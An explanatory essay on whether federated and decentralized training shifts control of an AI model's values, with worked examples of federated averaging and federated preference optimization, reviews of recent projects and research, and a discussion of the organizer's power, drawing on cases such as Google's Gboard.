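# Does decentralized training change who controls an AI model's values?

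## What decentralized training is and which decisions shape a model's values

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on data or machines that several parties hold. In ordinary, centralized training, a company gathers the data in its own storage and runs the whole computation in its own data centers. Decentralized training lets hospitals train a model together without showing one another their patients' records, and strangers can lend spare graphics processors to a training run over the internet.

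People usually decentralize training for privacy and cheaper computing, but some researchers also hope it will give the people whose data go into a model a say in how it behaves. If twenty hospitals, or twenty language communities, train one model together, who decides what counts as a good answer?

In 2020, twenty institutions on five continents, most of them hospitals, jointly trained a model to predict how much oxygen a COVID-19 patient would need. Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) report in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* that a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, developed the algorithm in March and that recruitment for the joint study began in June. The model learned to predict a score, which was 0 for a patient who needed only room air, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, 0.75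 for mechanical ventilation, and 1 for death. The sites prepared 16,148 cases, and the joint model scored 16% higher on average than models trained at single sites, on a standard measure of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients.

So the participating hospitals supplied cases, while the task came from the Boston team's algorithm. Few of the hospitals probably minded. Flores and colleagues chose outcomes they considered objective and left out inputs, such as reported symptoms, that vary with clinical custom. But basing the score on the treatment a patient received was still a choice. A hospital short of ventilators would report lower scores for equally sick patients.

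When twenty language communities train a chatbot together, the choice is much harder to overlook, because they may disagree about what a good answer is. For example, they may differ on whether frankness matters more than tact. Here, a model's values are the priorities its behavior shows when such considerations conflict. These may not match its answers to a survey about its opinions.

### Federated learning, step by step

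The best-known form of decentralized training is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and Google later used it for its phone keyboard. Each data holder (a person, community or institution whose data the model learns from) keeps its data, computes changes to the model locally, and sends only those changes, called an update, to a central server. The organizer, the party that starts the training and sets its rules, usually runs that server.

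Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round of training into five steps:

1. The server selects participants from those that meet its conditions. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, along with a training program.
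3. Each participant runs the program on its own data, which produces its update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model by the combined update.

Training a model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, each involving 50 to 5,000 devices. A project between organizations usually has 2 to 100 members. In both cases, the engineer in charge decides when to stop training, and the server supplies the program that turns data into a model update.

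Step four needs an aggregation rule, a formula by which many updates become one model. The rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging, weights each party by the amount of data it holds:

w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is the first party's model after local training, n₁ is the number of records that party trained on, and n is the total number of records across all K parties. Because all parties start the round from the same model, averaging their models is equivalent to averaging their updates.

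Take three parties with 600, 300 and 100 records, and look at a single weight in the model. Local training at each of the two larger parties raises that weight by 0.2. At the smallest party it lowers the weight by 1.0. The combined update is:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.10 = +0.08

The weight goes up. The smallest party's update was five times as large in the other direction, but the two larger parties' updates together counted for more.

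It still had some effect, because the weight would have risen by 0.2 if all three had agreed. It would also have prevailed on any weight that the others' data gave no reason to move. If both of their updates had been zero, its −1.0 would have lowered the weight by 0.1. Under this rule, a minority therefore has the most influence on matters where the rest of the data has no bearing, such as the grammar of a language that nobody else in the group uses, and the least where the parties conflict.

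Repeating the process does not help the smallest party. Federated averaging aims to reduce the total error

f(w) = (n₁/n)·F₁(w) + (n₂/n)·F₂(w) + … + (n_K/n)·F_K(w)

where F₁ is the model's average error on the first party's data, and so on. A party with a tenth of the records accounts for a tenth of the total in round one and still does in round five hundred.

This outcome depends on the organizer's aggregation rule. If the rule counted each party's update equally, the combined update would be (0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/3 = −0.2, and the weight would go down, even with the same records and local training.

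In federated learning, participants with more data can skew the shared model toward themselves, according to *What is federated learning?*, an explainer for IBM by Caballar and Stryker. Small parties still have good reason to join. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) reports a test on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals, in which the substantial gains over local training went mostly to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. These hospitals have the least influence on the shared model when the rule for combining updates weights them by dataset size, and they also have the most to lose by leaving.

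### Data, machines and authority

People call training "decentralized" when the data stays with many holders, when the computers belong to many owners, or when many parties share the authority to make decisions about the training and the finished model. The word has at least these three uses, and a project can decentralize any one of the three while keeping the others centralized.

Federated learning with a central server distributes the data and much of the computing, but the parties' agreement determines who has authority. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that participants must still place some trust in the server. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organizations, mostly in health care and finance. In every deployment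 they learned of, a single trusted party coordinated the work. One interviewee said that an "inner circle" of more experienced members leads the larger consortia, while an outer circle is content to take part. Contracts set the training protocol and the terms on which members may use the model. Twenty hospitals with enough bargaining power can therefore get voting rights written into a contract, but the software doesn't provide those rights by itself.

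Training between peers needs no server. Each party repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbors in a network and then adjusts the result on its own data, and the separate copies gradually converge. Removing the server further decentralizes the computation, but Avent and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the model, the algorithm and its settings, and fix things when they go wrong. That may be a central authority, the participant who proposed the task, or the whole group through some procedure for reaching agreement.

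Another line of work spreads out only the machines. Ordinary training of a large model requires its processors to exchange data at every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Eight groups training this way matched the results of fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google DeepMind team, describes a newer version whose central synchronizer does not wait for slow or broken groups and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

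DiLoCo is closely related to federated averaging mathematically, but differs in what goes into the average. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the workers pursue the same objective on separate parts of the same dataset. A compute contributor, a party that lends machines to such a run, brings no data of its own and so adds no distinct perspective to the average.

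Two recent runs opened this kind of training to the public. In one, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants trained a language model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. They didn't need approval in advance, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which rules out most private individuals. The model was competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B.

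The rules of that run gave participants very little discretion. The organizers assigned each participant a portion of the training text. A component called the validator scored the updates and selected which ones counted in each round. It gave a negative score to any update that did not improve the model's predictions on the assigned text more than on other text. This check was meant to catch participants who copied others' work, but it would also tend to penalize anyone who trained on texts of their own choosing. The developers later fine-tuned the model themselves, offline.

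*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributing computers trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. Each computer held only one section of the model, so no participant could take the whole of it. The team presents this as a path to models that contributors own collectively. But a single component, the Authorizer, admitted participants and assigned them their places, and Pluralis, the company behind the project, hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. Collective ownership would need rules about who directs Pluralis's part of the system, and splitting up the weights does not provide those rules.

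### Privacy techniques and influence

Keeping records local does not by itself make them safe. A data protection report from the European Union (2025) warns that an attacker can sometimes infer sensitive information from the updates, and that nobody should assume updates or finished models are anonymous. Organizers use two main techniques to defend against such attacks.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual update. In the example above, the server would obtain the combined +0.08 but not the −1.0 included in it.

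Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a participant from the result. The usual method is to cap the size of each contribution and add random noise. This guarantees that adding or removing one participant's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and, generally, more noise. Depending on the design, the guarantee can cover a single record or everything one party contributes.

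Both techniques protect data holders from a prying organizer, but both have a drawback for anyone who hopes to influence the model. Secure aggregation hides disagreement, so an organizer who sees only the combined update of +0.08 cannot tell that a tenth of the data pushed strongly in the opposite direction. Differential privacy limits influence more directly. With a cap of 0.2 on each update, the smallest party's −1.0 becomes −0.2, and the combined update rises from +0.08 to +0.16 before any noise is added. If the privacy guarantee covers a party's whole contribution, outsiders can barely detect whether that party took part, which means its participation can barely change the model.

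### Post-training and preference data

The oxygen model's target was a number in a medical record, but a chatbot learns what counts as a good answer in two stages. Developers first train it to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and norms. Much of post-training relies on preference data, records of which of two answers a person judged better.

Developers commonly use such records in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a second model, the reward model, to people's judgments and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Both methods penalize the chatbot for moving too far from a fixed reference model, normally the version from before this stage. The developer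 sets the strength of that penalty, which affects how far people's preferences can move the chatbot from its starting point.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, observe that almost all work of this kind assumes that the developer collects the preference data in one place. They want to replace that with federated or peer-to-peer post-training, but they acknowledge that when two communities rank the same pair of answers in opposite order, their updates can point in opposite directions, and plain averaging then produces a model that satisfies neither. This is the same problem as in the three-party example, with judgments about good answers in place of records. Their experiments are very small (a 16-million-weight model, 120 preference pairs and five simulated participants), so they illustrate the problem more than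 they test a remedy.

### The decisions that shape a model's values

Seven decisions matter most for a model's values: the starting model, the objective, the admission and weighting of data, the aggregation rule, post-training, release, and withdrawal.

Someone has to choose one starting model for all participants, because averaging their models fails otherwise. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random weights, but better than either network alone when they started from the same weights. In a large language model project, the common starting point may well be an existing model, with behaviors it acquired before any participants joined.

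The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as prediction error or agreement with human preferences. In the typical process that Avent and colleagues describe, an engineer identifies the problem before any data holder takes part. Participants then affect how the model handles that problem and how well it performs, but they do not get to choose a different one.

Decisions about which data to include and how to weight it determine whose records count and how much. Some exclusions are unintentional. For example, McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times, so a server that selects only charging phones may select more from one group than the other at a given hour.

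The aggregation rule determines what happens when updates conflict. In the example, size-weighted averaging gave +0.08 and equal weighting gave −0.2. Taking the median, the middle value when the updates are sorted, gives +0.2. The median is a simple case of robust aggregation, which limits or discards updates far from the rest. Organizers use such rules to defend against poisoning, in which someone supplies data or updates meant to make a model misbehave. In the example, this defense leaves the smallest party with no effect, because the median stays at +0.2 whatever number that party sends.

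Post-training comes late, and whoever controls it can change or suppress tendencies the model learned earlier in training. A project may decentralize all of its early training and still leave post-training to a few employees, as the Covenant-72B run did.

Release covers who may use the finished model, modify it or put it into a product. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* that release should be treated separately from consent, because a contributor can agree to the training and still have no say in what happens to the model. Avent and colleagues note that in engineering practice, the owner of an application sets the launch process, usually without regard to how the model was trained. Open release gives others some control. The Covenant-72B team published its weights under a permissive license, so a community with enough skill and hardware can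 retrain its own copy, though it cannot alter anyone else's.

Finally, a data holder can easily withdraw from a federated project by no longer sending updates. Its past updates stay in the weights, however, and Perry and colleagues note that what a model has learned is not erased on request. Because the party kept its records, it can still refuse to join the next round, whereas in centralized training it would have handed over a copy and have little left to withhold. This gives it leverage, the power to obtain a change in the model by contributing, withholding or withdrawing data. How much leverage it has depends on how badly the organizer needs its data. If it owns only 100 of 1,000 records, the others may carry on without it.

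Four views compete over what all this means for control of a model's values:

- Distributed training lets communities shape a model's values, because they can contribute their own data and preferences without surrendering them; Jiang and colleagues hold this view, although they list control of the aggregation server among the questions still open.
- Whoever organizes the training keeps control, because, as Perry and colleagues put it, federated learning distributes the computation while the model stays with the party that convened it.
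- More contributors mainly mean more ways to attack the model, since every participant who can improve it can also try to corrupt it.
- Leverage comes from organized refusal, in which data holders withhold or withdraw their data together, perhaps through a data trust, where a trustee manages data for others' benefit, or a data cooperative, which its members own.

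## The case that distributed training lets communities shape a model's values

Jiang and colleagues make their case for distributed post-training on grounds of privacy, pluralism and robustness.

Jiang and colleagues argue that ratings can be surprisingly personal. A clinician who rates a model's answer to a diagnostic question may reveal something about a patient. A lawyer's rating may reflect privileged deliberation, and a citizen's rating of political commentary expresses a political opinion. European data protection law lets organizations process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and restricts its reuse for other purposes. Jiang and colleagues do not call central collection illegal, since its legality depends on consent, de-identification and jurisdiction. But they expect that many people with useful judgments cannot or will not share them with a developer.

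The pluralism argument bears most directly on values. A developer who collects judgments centrally has to recruit, check and pay the people who give them, and tends to look where doing so is easy, so English-speaking, Western and high-income perspectives end up overrepresented. Jiang and colleagues argue that if the judgments could stay where they are, a rural hospital in Kenya, a legal clinic in Bangladesh and a community media organization in Bolivia could all help train a shared model without giving up their data.

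A central dataset gives attackers a single target, and poisoning it once can affect every product built on it. An attacker who joins a distributed project controls only one contribution, and robust aggregation can limit that contribution's influence. However, Jiang and colleagues concede that no existing method can reliably tell an attacker from a community with unusual but sincere views.

Singh, Lu and colleagues go further in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab, and propose that participants find one another and train together without a central coordinator. They see the coordinator in federated learning as a defect because it lets a few organizations control access and forces everyone else's incentives to align with theirs. Under their proposal, data cooperatives and similar bodies would manage consent, software would handle routine matters such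 as how long to keep data, and members would vote on major changes to a model. A patient could leave one collective and take their data to another. Members' influence would therefore come from votes and exit rights, which somebody has to set up alongside the training. Singh and colleagues also warn that decentralized systems tend to re-centralize, as cryptocurrency did around a few large exchanges, and that they make it harder to establish who is at fault when something goes wrong.

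### Direct preference optimization from scratch

How much say a community gets from the training itself depends on how the training uses the community's judgments. Most of the proposals here build on direct preference optimization. A language model assigns a probability to any possible answer, so a developer can check how likely it is to produce the preferred and the rejected answer in each preference record.

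The method compares the model in training, π, with the fixed reference model, π_ref. For each record it computes a margin:

h = β × [log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

The margin is positive if training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer, compared with the reference. A larger β ties the model more closely to the reference because the model doesn't have to move as far to gain a given margin.

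The loss for that record, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h))

The function σ turns the margin h into a number that represents the probability that the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so h is 0, σ(h) is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

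### Two communities that disagree

The federated form sums the parties' losses, usually weighting each party by its share of the records, as federated averaging does. *OpenFedLLM* (2024) proposed an early version, in which the reference model had already been trained to follow instructions and stayed fixed throughout.

Take two communities that always disagree about whether a frank answer or a tactful one is better. The larger one prefers frankness and has a weight of 0.8. The smaller one prefers tact and has a weight of 0.2. If h is the margin in favor of the frank answer, the total loss is

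L(h) = −0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h)

The loss has slope σ(h) − 0.8, so it is lowest where σ(h) = 0.8. There, the model prefers the frank answer with probability 0.8, and the margin h is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

This is worse for the smaller community than no training. Its loss rises from 0.69 to −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, while the larger community's falls to about 0.22. The two communities still disagree when training stops. It stops because their pulls on the margin cancel, since the smaller community's data pulls four times as hard as the larger community's but has a quarter of the weight.

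When the weights are equal, the loss is instead lowest at h = 0. Since h is the margin relative to the reference, the odds between the two answers then stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model gave the frank answer three times out of four, the trained model does too, so in a deadlock the result depends on whoever chose the starting model.

The 0.8 is also a value in the loss, and the chatbot's answers can be far more lopsided. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the model that minimizes the loss favors the frank one by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are four to one. With β = 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their experiment, they are about a million to one. A short training run would move the model toward those odds but stop well before reaching them. So the smaller community, with a fifth of the weight, may get far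 less than a fifth of the answers.

None of this arithmetic depends on where the records are. Suppose each community takes one ordinary training step per round, using all its records. It moves the weights from w to w − ηg, where g is the slope of its own loss and η is the step size. The weighted average of the two results is

w − η(0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂)

That is exactly the step a developer would take with all the records in one place, although the match is only approximate when each round has several local steps. The weighting rule determines how the disagreement between the two communities is resolved, and a developer with a central dataset could just as easily count them equally.

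So the pluralism argument does show that federated training can bring in communities that would otherwise stay out. If the smaller community would never have handed over its records, federated training raises its weight from 0 to 0.2, and the chatbot learns to be somewhat less frank than it otherwise would. The argument does not show that keeping its data local gives a community any advantage in a disagreement.

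### Training without a server

Peers can also train on their preference data without a server. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) derives the conditions under which training converges with and without a server. Without one, the standard averaging scheme gives every peer the same weight, however many records it holds.

Removing the server therefore changes the result in the example from 0.8 to indifference if each community runs one node. If the larger community registers as four nodes, the result returns to 0.8, so somebody still has to decide who may run a node, and how many. Jiang also proves that any guarantee of convergence has to depend on how far the parties' preferences differ, so better engineering cannot remove that dependence.

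One objection is that nobody can be held responsible for a system with no server. Jiang and colleagues take this seriously because the EU's AI Act requires an identifiable deployer. They answer that the nodes could be known institutions bound by agreements, with tamper-evident logs and a small group of nodes that audit the rest. They still regard a fully serverless system as the ideal, but in practice they aim for a nearly decentralized one with someone accountable.

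### Reference drift

Preference training complicates federated learning because its loss depends on a reference model as well as the model being trained. If two parties use different references, the same model has a different margin for each party, and the server averages updates computed relative to different starting points. Jiang and colleagues call this reference drift.

Drift works like a hidden change in the weights. If β is 1 in the example and the smaller community's reference already favors the tactful answer by four to one, the shared model looks even further from what that community wants when measured against that reference. The community's data therefore pulls harder, and the minimum shifts from 0.80 to about 0.77.

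Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two parties that have opposite preferences, each with a reference that leans toward its own favorite. The updates cancel and the model stalls because the parties disagree. Jiang and colleagues say a shared reference would prevent this, but with equal weights and opposite preferences, the updates would still cancel as soon as the model matched the shared reference, as in the deadlock above.

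In their proposed fix, called a synchronized reference update, the server sends everyone the current shared model every few rounds as a new reference. Without a server, each node resets its reference to an average of its neighbors' models. *OpenFedLLM* avoids the problem more simply by giving everyone the same fixed reference. This also keeps the model tied to its original behavior, whereas each reset lets the model move away from a new starting point.

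The team compared these options in its small experiment. The network had no prior training, and the team adjusted only 4,096 of its 16 million weights. Half of the 120 preference pairs came from conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and half from Reddit answers ranked by upvotes. Three of the five simulated participants held mostly conversations and two held mostly Reddit answers. After 50 rounds the losses were roughly as follows:

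| Set-up | Loss |
|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.42 |
| No server, each node's reference frozen | 0.55 |
| Server, references reset every 4 rounds | 0.62 |
| Server, references not synchronized | 0.68–0.70 |
| No server, references reset every 4 rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

An untrained model has a loss of 0.69, so the two set-ups in the bottom rows learned almost nothing. The fix helped when there was a server, but without one it turned the best distributed method into one of the two worst. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a reference that kept changing before the nodes could use it.

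Some of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A reset makes the model and its reference identical, or nearly so, which by itself returns the loss to about 0.69. If the team measured loss against the current reference, the losses for runs with resets reflect only the progress since the latest reset and are not comparable with those for the other runs.

Jiang and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration, not as evidence of readiness for use. Its main gap on the question of control is that all three measures (loss, success on held-out pairs, and the distance between participants' models) are averages, so they do not show whether the conversation group or the Reddit group got its way.

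### Rules that protect the worst-served group

Jiang and colleagues respond to the problem of averaging conflicting preferences by arguing that centralized training faces the same conflicts and usually settles them in favor of the majority. They add that distributed training can use a better method than averaging. Several research teams have tried to build one.

One approach changes how the server combines the groups' judgments. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), groups jointly trained a small model that predicts each group's preferences, without pooling their data. Training converged 46% faster than the centralized version and scored 4% better on alignment, with nearly the same fairness between groups. The similar fairness fits the example above, since moving the data does not change the balance between groups.

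The same team's next paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), states that the choice of aggregation rule determines "whose preferences are prioritized and whose are marginalized." In their follow-up, *APPA* (2026), the server generates answers, each group scores them locally, and the server combines the scores and uses the result to train the model. *APPA* compares three rules for combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and an adaptive rule that gives more emphasis to groups with low scores in earlier rounds. Under the adaptive rule, a group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets a coefficient about 2.7 times as large.

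The team tested the rules on two opinion surveys, one grouped by country and the other by US demographic group, using three models with 0.6 to 3 billion weights. The adaptive rule improved the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. For the smallest model on the US survey, however, the lowest-score rule reached an average of 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule.

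These results are encouraging for a community that fears being outvoted, but they have limits. The task was to produce one set of percentages for each survey question that came close to every group's answers. This was possible only because the groups' answers overlap, and it would not work for two communities that always disagree. Matching survey answers is also different from acting on a group's priorities when they conflict, and whoever runs the server picks the rule.

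### Settling trade-offs locally

*FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the decision to the participants. Each participant calculates two directions for changing the model, one to make it more helpful and one to make it more harmless. It then looks for a combination that improves both and sends the server a single update. The server only averages the updates it receives.

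With eight participants and a model of about a billion weights, helpfulness was higher and steadier under FIRM than under a method in which the server resolves the conflict, and harmlessness was about the same. But the blending needs a stabilizing term. When the team removed it in a test with two participants, chance differences between the participants' samples made their blends diverge, and the model did worse.

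The team also used a version of that term to adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, by raising the preference for one or the other. In these tests each setting produced one shared model, so the communities would still have to agree on a setting or accept the organizer's. In another test, half the participants judged helpfulness with a different scoring model, and training followed almost the same path. Nourzad and colleagues rightly count this as robustness, but it also suggests that a community with its own standard of helpfulness might have little effect on the result. However, the two general-purpose scoring models may not have disagreed very much. The team leaves models that accommodate different users' values to future work.

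### One model that adapts to each group

The most direct way to satisfy two communities that want opposite things is to have the model behave differently for each. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarize each participant's preferences in a list of 32 numbers and feed that list to the model that judges answers. The judging model can then favor helpfulness for one participant and harmlessness for another.

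In their tests, some participants held only judgments about helpfulness and the rest only judgments about harmlessness. The team varied the split, which makes this the closest experimental match to the 0.8 and 0.2 example. The win rates below are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than an untuned baseline's. The single-standard method is FedBiscuit, which came earlier.

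| Participants (helpfulness / harmlessness) | Method | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | Single standard | 51.2 | 70.2 |
| 80% / 20% | Personalized | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| 20% / 80% | Single standard | 44.2 | 78.2 |
| 20% / 80% | Personalized | 64.9 | 90.3 |

When the helpfulness camp shrank from 80% to 20% of participants, its win rate fell by 7 points under the single standard and by about 3 points with personalization. With personalization, both camps did better than under the single standard, whichever was larger. This is the best evidence so far that a distributed method can soften majority rule, although the model had only half a billion weights and the researchers knew in advance that there were two camps to separate.

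The organizer's position hardly changes, though. The server collects the numerical summaries, sorts participants into camps, and does the final training of the chatbot. Koo and colleagues' method keeps the raw judgments private, but the organizer still gets a compact description of each participant's preferences and the finished model.

### Personal adapters

A personal adapter gives a community more control. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. A typical adapter has 12,288 weights for a block of 589,824 in the shared model. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a method in which participants train the shared weights together and each also trains an adapter that never leaves its own machines. In the example, the larger community's adapter could make its copy of the model more frank and the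 smaller community's adapter could make its copy more tactful, so the shared weights would no longer have to favor one or the other.

This idea deserves more evidence than it has. Jiang and Sarkar used a model with 82 million weights and five participants with 120 preference pairs each. After training, each participant's copy ranked 75% to 85% of its pairs correctly, but it had trained on those same pairs. Federated training without adapters reached comparable accuracy. The adapters' clear advantage was that the shared weights came closer to converging, which helps training but does not show that the adapters served the communities better.

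Sharing a model can help communities with few records, even if each ends up with its own version. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) describes a method that groups participants with compatible preferences, trains a common starting model for each group, and then adapts it to each participant. In a test with 15 participants who had 20 examples each, starting from the group's model scored 0.820 on a measure of how good a range of trade-offs the models offered, compared with 0.728 for training alone. The organizer sets the number of groups, so a community with few allies may still have to share a starting model with others whose priorities differ from its own.

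A community with its own adapter can decide how its copy of the model behaves, and no majority can outvote it. But it gains no influence over the copies that everyone else uses, and it still depends on the shared weights underneath. If the organizer replaces those weights, the adapter may no longer have the effect the community trained it for. The community also needs no one's permission to change its adapter, whether to make its copy more tactful or to remove a safeguard. Jiang and colleagues list as an open question how to enforce safety rules across a whole project when each participant has its own adapter.

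## The case that whoever organizes the training keeps control

A community can adapt its own copy of a model only if whoever holds the shared weights gives it one. Perry and colleagues, researchers at art and technology departments in London and New York, think this holder keeps most of the power. They first object that people use the word "federated" for two very different arrangements.

In the federated social web, groups run their own servers and exchange posts through a common standard. Each group decides what its server hosts and which other servers it connects to. If it dislikes another group's decision, it can disconnect from that group and still have a working network. In federated learning, by contrast, participants run calculations on their own data and send the results to a server, which uses them to build a model that usually belongs to whoever set up the training. A participant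 who leaves keeps its data, but the model stays with the organizer.

Perry and colleagues think federated learning gets its reputation for self-government from the social web, which earned it. They accept that the privacy claim is mostly accurate, since personal data stay on the device. But data protection law mainly covers information about identifiable people, so once nobody can identify a person from the model, a community that agreed to the training may have no say over who uses the model or how they change it.

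They don't claim that federated training has to work this way. In their words, federation is "a protocol, not a politics", and the same software could serve a self-governing group or a company that wants its users' data. Their argument is therefore about the terms on which people train together, which vary widely between projects.

### Storage, circulation and learning

Perry and colleagues separate three layers at which a creative community can control its work:

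- **Storage:** where the files are and who can reach them.
- **Circulation:** the terms on which the work moves, including credit, licensing, payment and the right to withdraw it.
- **Learning:** who may train a model on the work and under what conditions, and who then holds, adapts and governs the model.

They find that artists have gained control of the first two layers but have so far won only the right to consent at the third. Members of one artists' cooperative, the TRANSFER Data Trust, can withdraw work from their shared archive, but there is no way to withdraw it from a model trained on it. Fifteen British choirs agreed to let their singing be used as training data for an exhibition at Serpentine, a London gallery, but they don't decide who may adapt the model afterwards.

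These few examples from the arts show that control over models is rare there, but not that it is hard to get. A choir could consent on the condition that it gets a vote on release, but it would need enough bargaining power to have the condition accepted and a contract that binds the other side. Creative Commons, the licensing organization, has proposed signals that let creators ask for any model trained on their work to be open, but developers can choose whether to honor them.

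Running the project themselves might not solve the artists' problem either. Perry and colleagues point out that someone has to operate the machines and maintain the model, and this unpaid work falls to whoever can afford to do it. The best-resourced members of a federation of equals can end up controlling it, much like the "inner circle" in the health care consortia.

There is also a technical obstacle, because engineers designed federated learning for thousands or millions of interchangeable participants. If twenty artists' studios train a model together, the differences between them may be the whole reason to collaborate, but averaging smooths out those differences. Perry and colleagues consider it an open question whether any current aggregation method can preserve them.

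### Who should run the server

If the organizer has this much power, it matters what kind of organization it is. *The governance of federated learning* (Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025) presents a framework for choosing which kind to use, based on a workshop and interviews with 15 experts from health care, finance and energy. The three researchers work on federated learning projects themselves.

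The argument starts with the server's operator, who chooses the aggregation rule and the schedule for updates, handles security, and has to get everyone to label their data in the same way. If one hospital marks the swelling around a tumor as part of the tumor and another doesn't, somebody has to decide which is right before the model can learn anything consistent. This decision affects the finished model as much as any formula does.

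Barbereau and colleagues suggest that a group choose its organizer based on whether its members compete or cooperate over data, whether training will use a central server, and who will own the model. They found only a few mature federated projects and applied these criteria to four of them. Three were medical consortia with shared ownership, and the fourth was Google's phone keyboard, which Google runs in-house and owns outright.

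One of the medical consortia, a German radiology network called RACOON, uses a central server but shares ownership of its models. That counts against a simple version of the organizer-control view, in which whoever has the server controls the model. An agreement between members can remove some of the opportunities to control the model that a central server gives its operator.

Barbereau and colleagues also discuss handing the server to a neutral third party. For example, a financial regulator with no commercial interest in the model could run the server for a group of banks that want to detect fraud. This would protect the banks from one another, but the banks or the regulator would still have to decide which transactions count as suspicious.

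The framework largely leaves out the choice of objective. Barbereau and colleagues borrow a definition of governance that covers both defining the problem and coordinating the participants, but they concentrate on coordination. They return to this gap near the end, observing that whoever initiates a collaboration typically controls it, because the initiator largely decides how the group will govern itself. They add that an initiator that wants to lock in its customers might even remove the separate organizer to leave users with less power, so a project can become less democratic by removing its central coordinator.

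A participant's bargaining power also depends on when it joins, because each new participant improves the model by less than the one before, and accuracy eventually stops rising. Those who joined early may then argue that latecomers deserve a smaller share. They can also credibly threaten to leave, while the seventieth hospital to join has little to bargain with.

### Google's keyboard

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the plainest case for the organizer-control view. Hard, Rao and colleagues at Google described its design in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018). The phones trained a small network, with about 1.4 million weights, to guess the next word a person would type. If someone has typed "see you at the", the network gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, and the phone computes

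loss = −log p(the word the person typed next)

If the person typed "station" and the network had assigned that word a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The phone's update makes "station" more likely in that context.

Google chose this objective before any phone took part. It also fixed a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the network could not learn to suggest a word outside that list however often people typed it. Phones could take part only if they had at least 2 gigabytes of memory and were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. The memory requirement excluded some of the cheapest devices. Google also decided when the model was good enough and whether to put it into the keyboard.

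Over 3,000 rounds of training, 1.5 million phones processed about 600 million sentences. Each phone processed 400 sentences on average, so a typical user had less than a millionth of the total weight. Users have no way to coordinate, and most probably don't know that a training round is taking place. They can switch to another keyboard, but Google would not notice losing one user in 1.5 million.

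Even so, federated training gave users as a group more influence over which words the model predicted than central training would have, though no more say over what the model was for. Hard and colleagues also trained the same kind of network centrally, on text logged on Google's servers, and the federated version predicted words better. They attribute this to better data, since the phones held text that people had actually typed into the keyboard.

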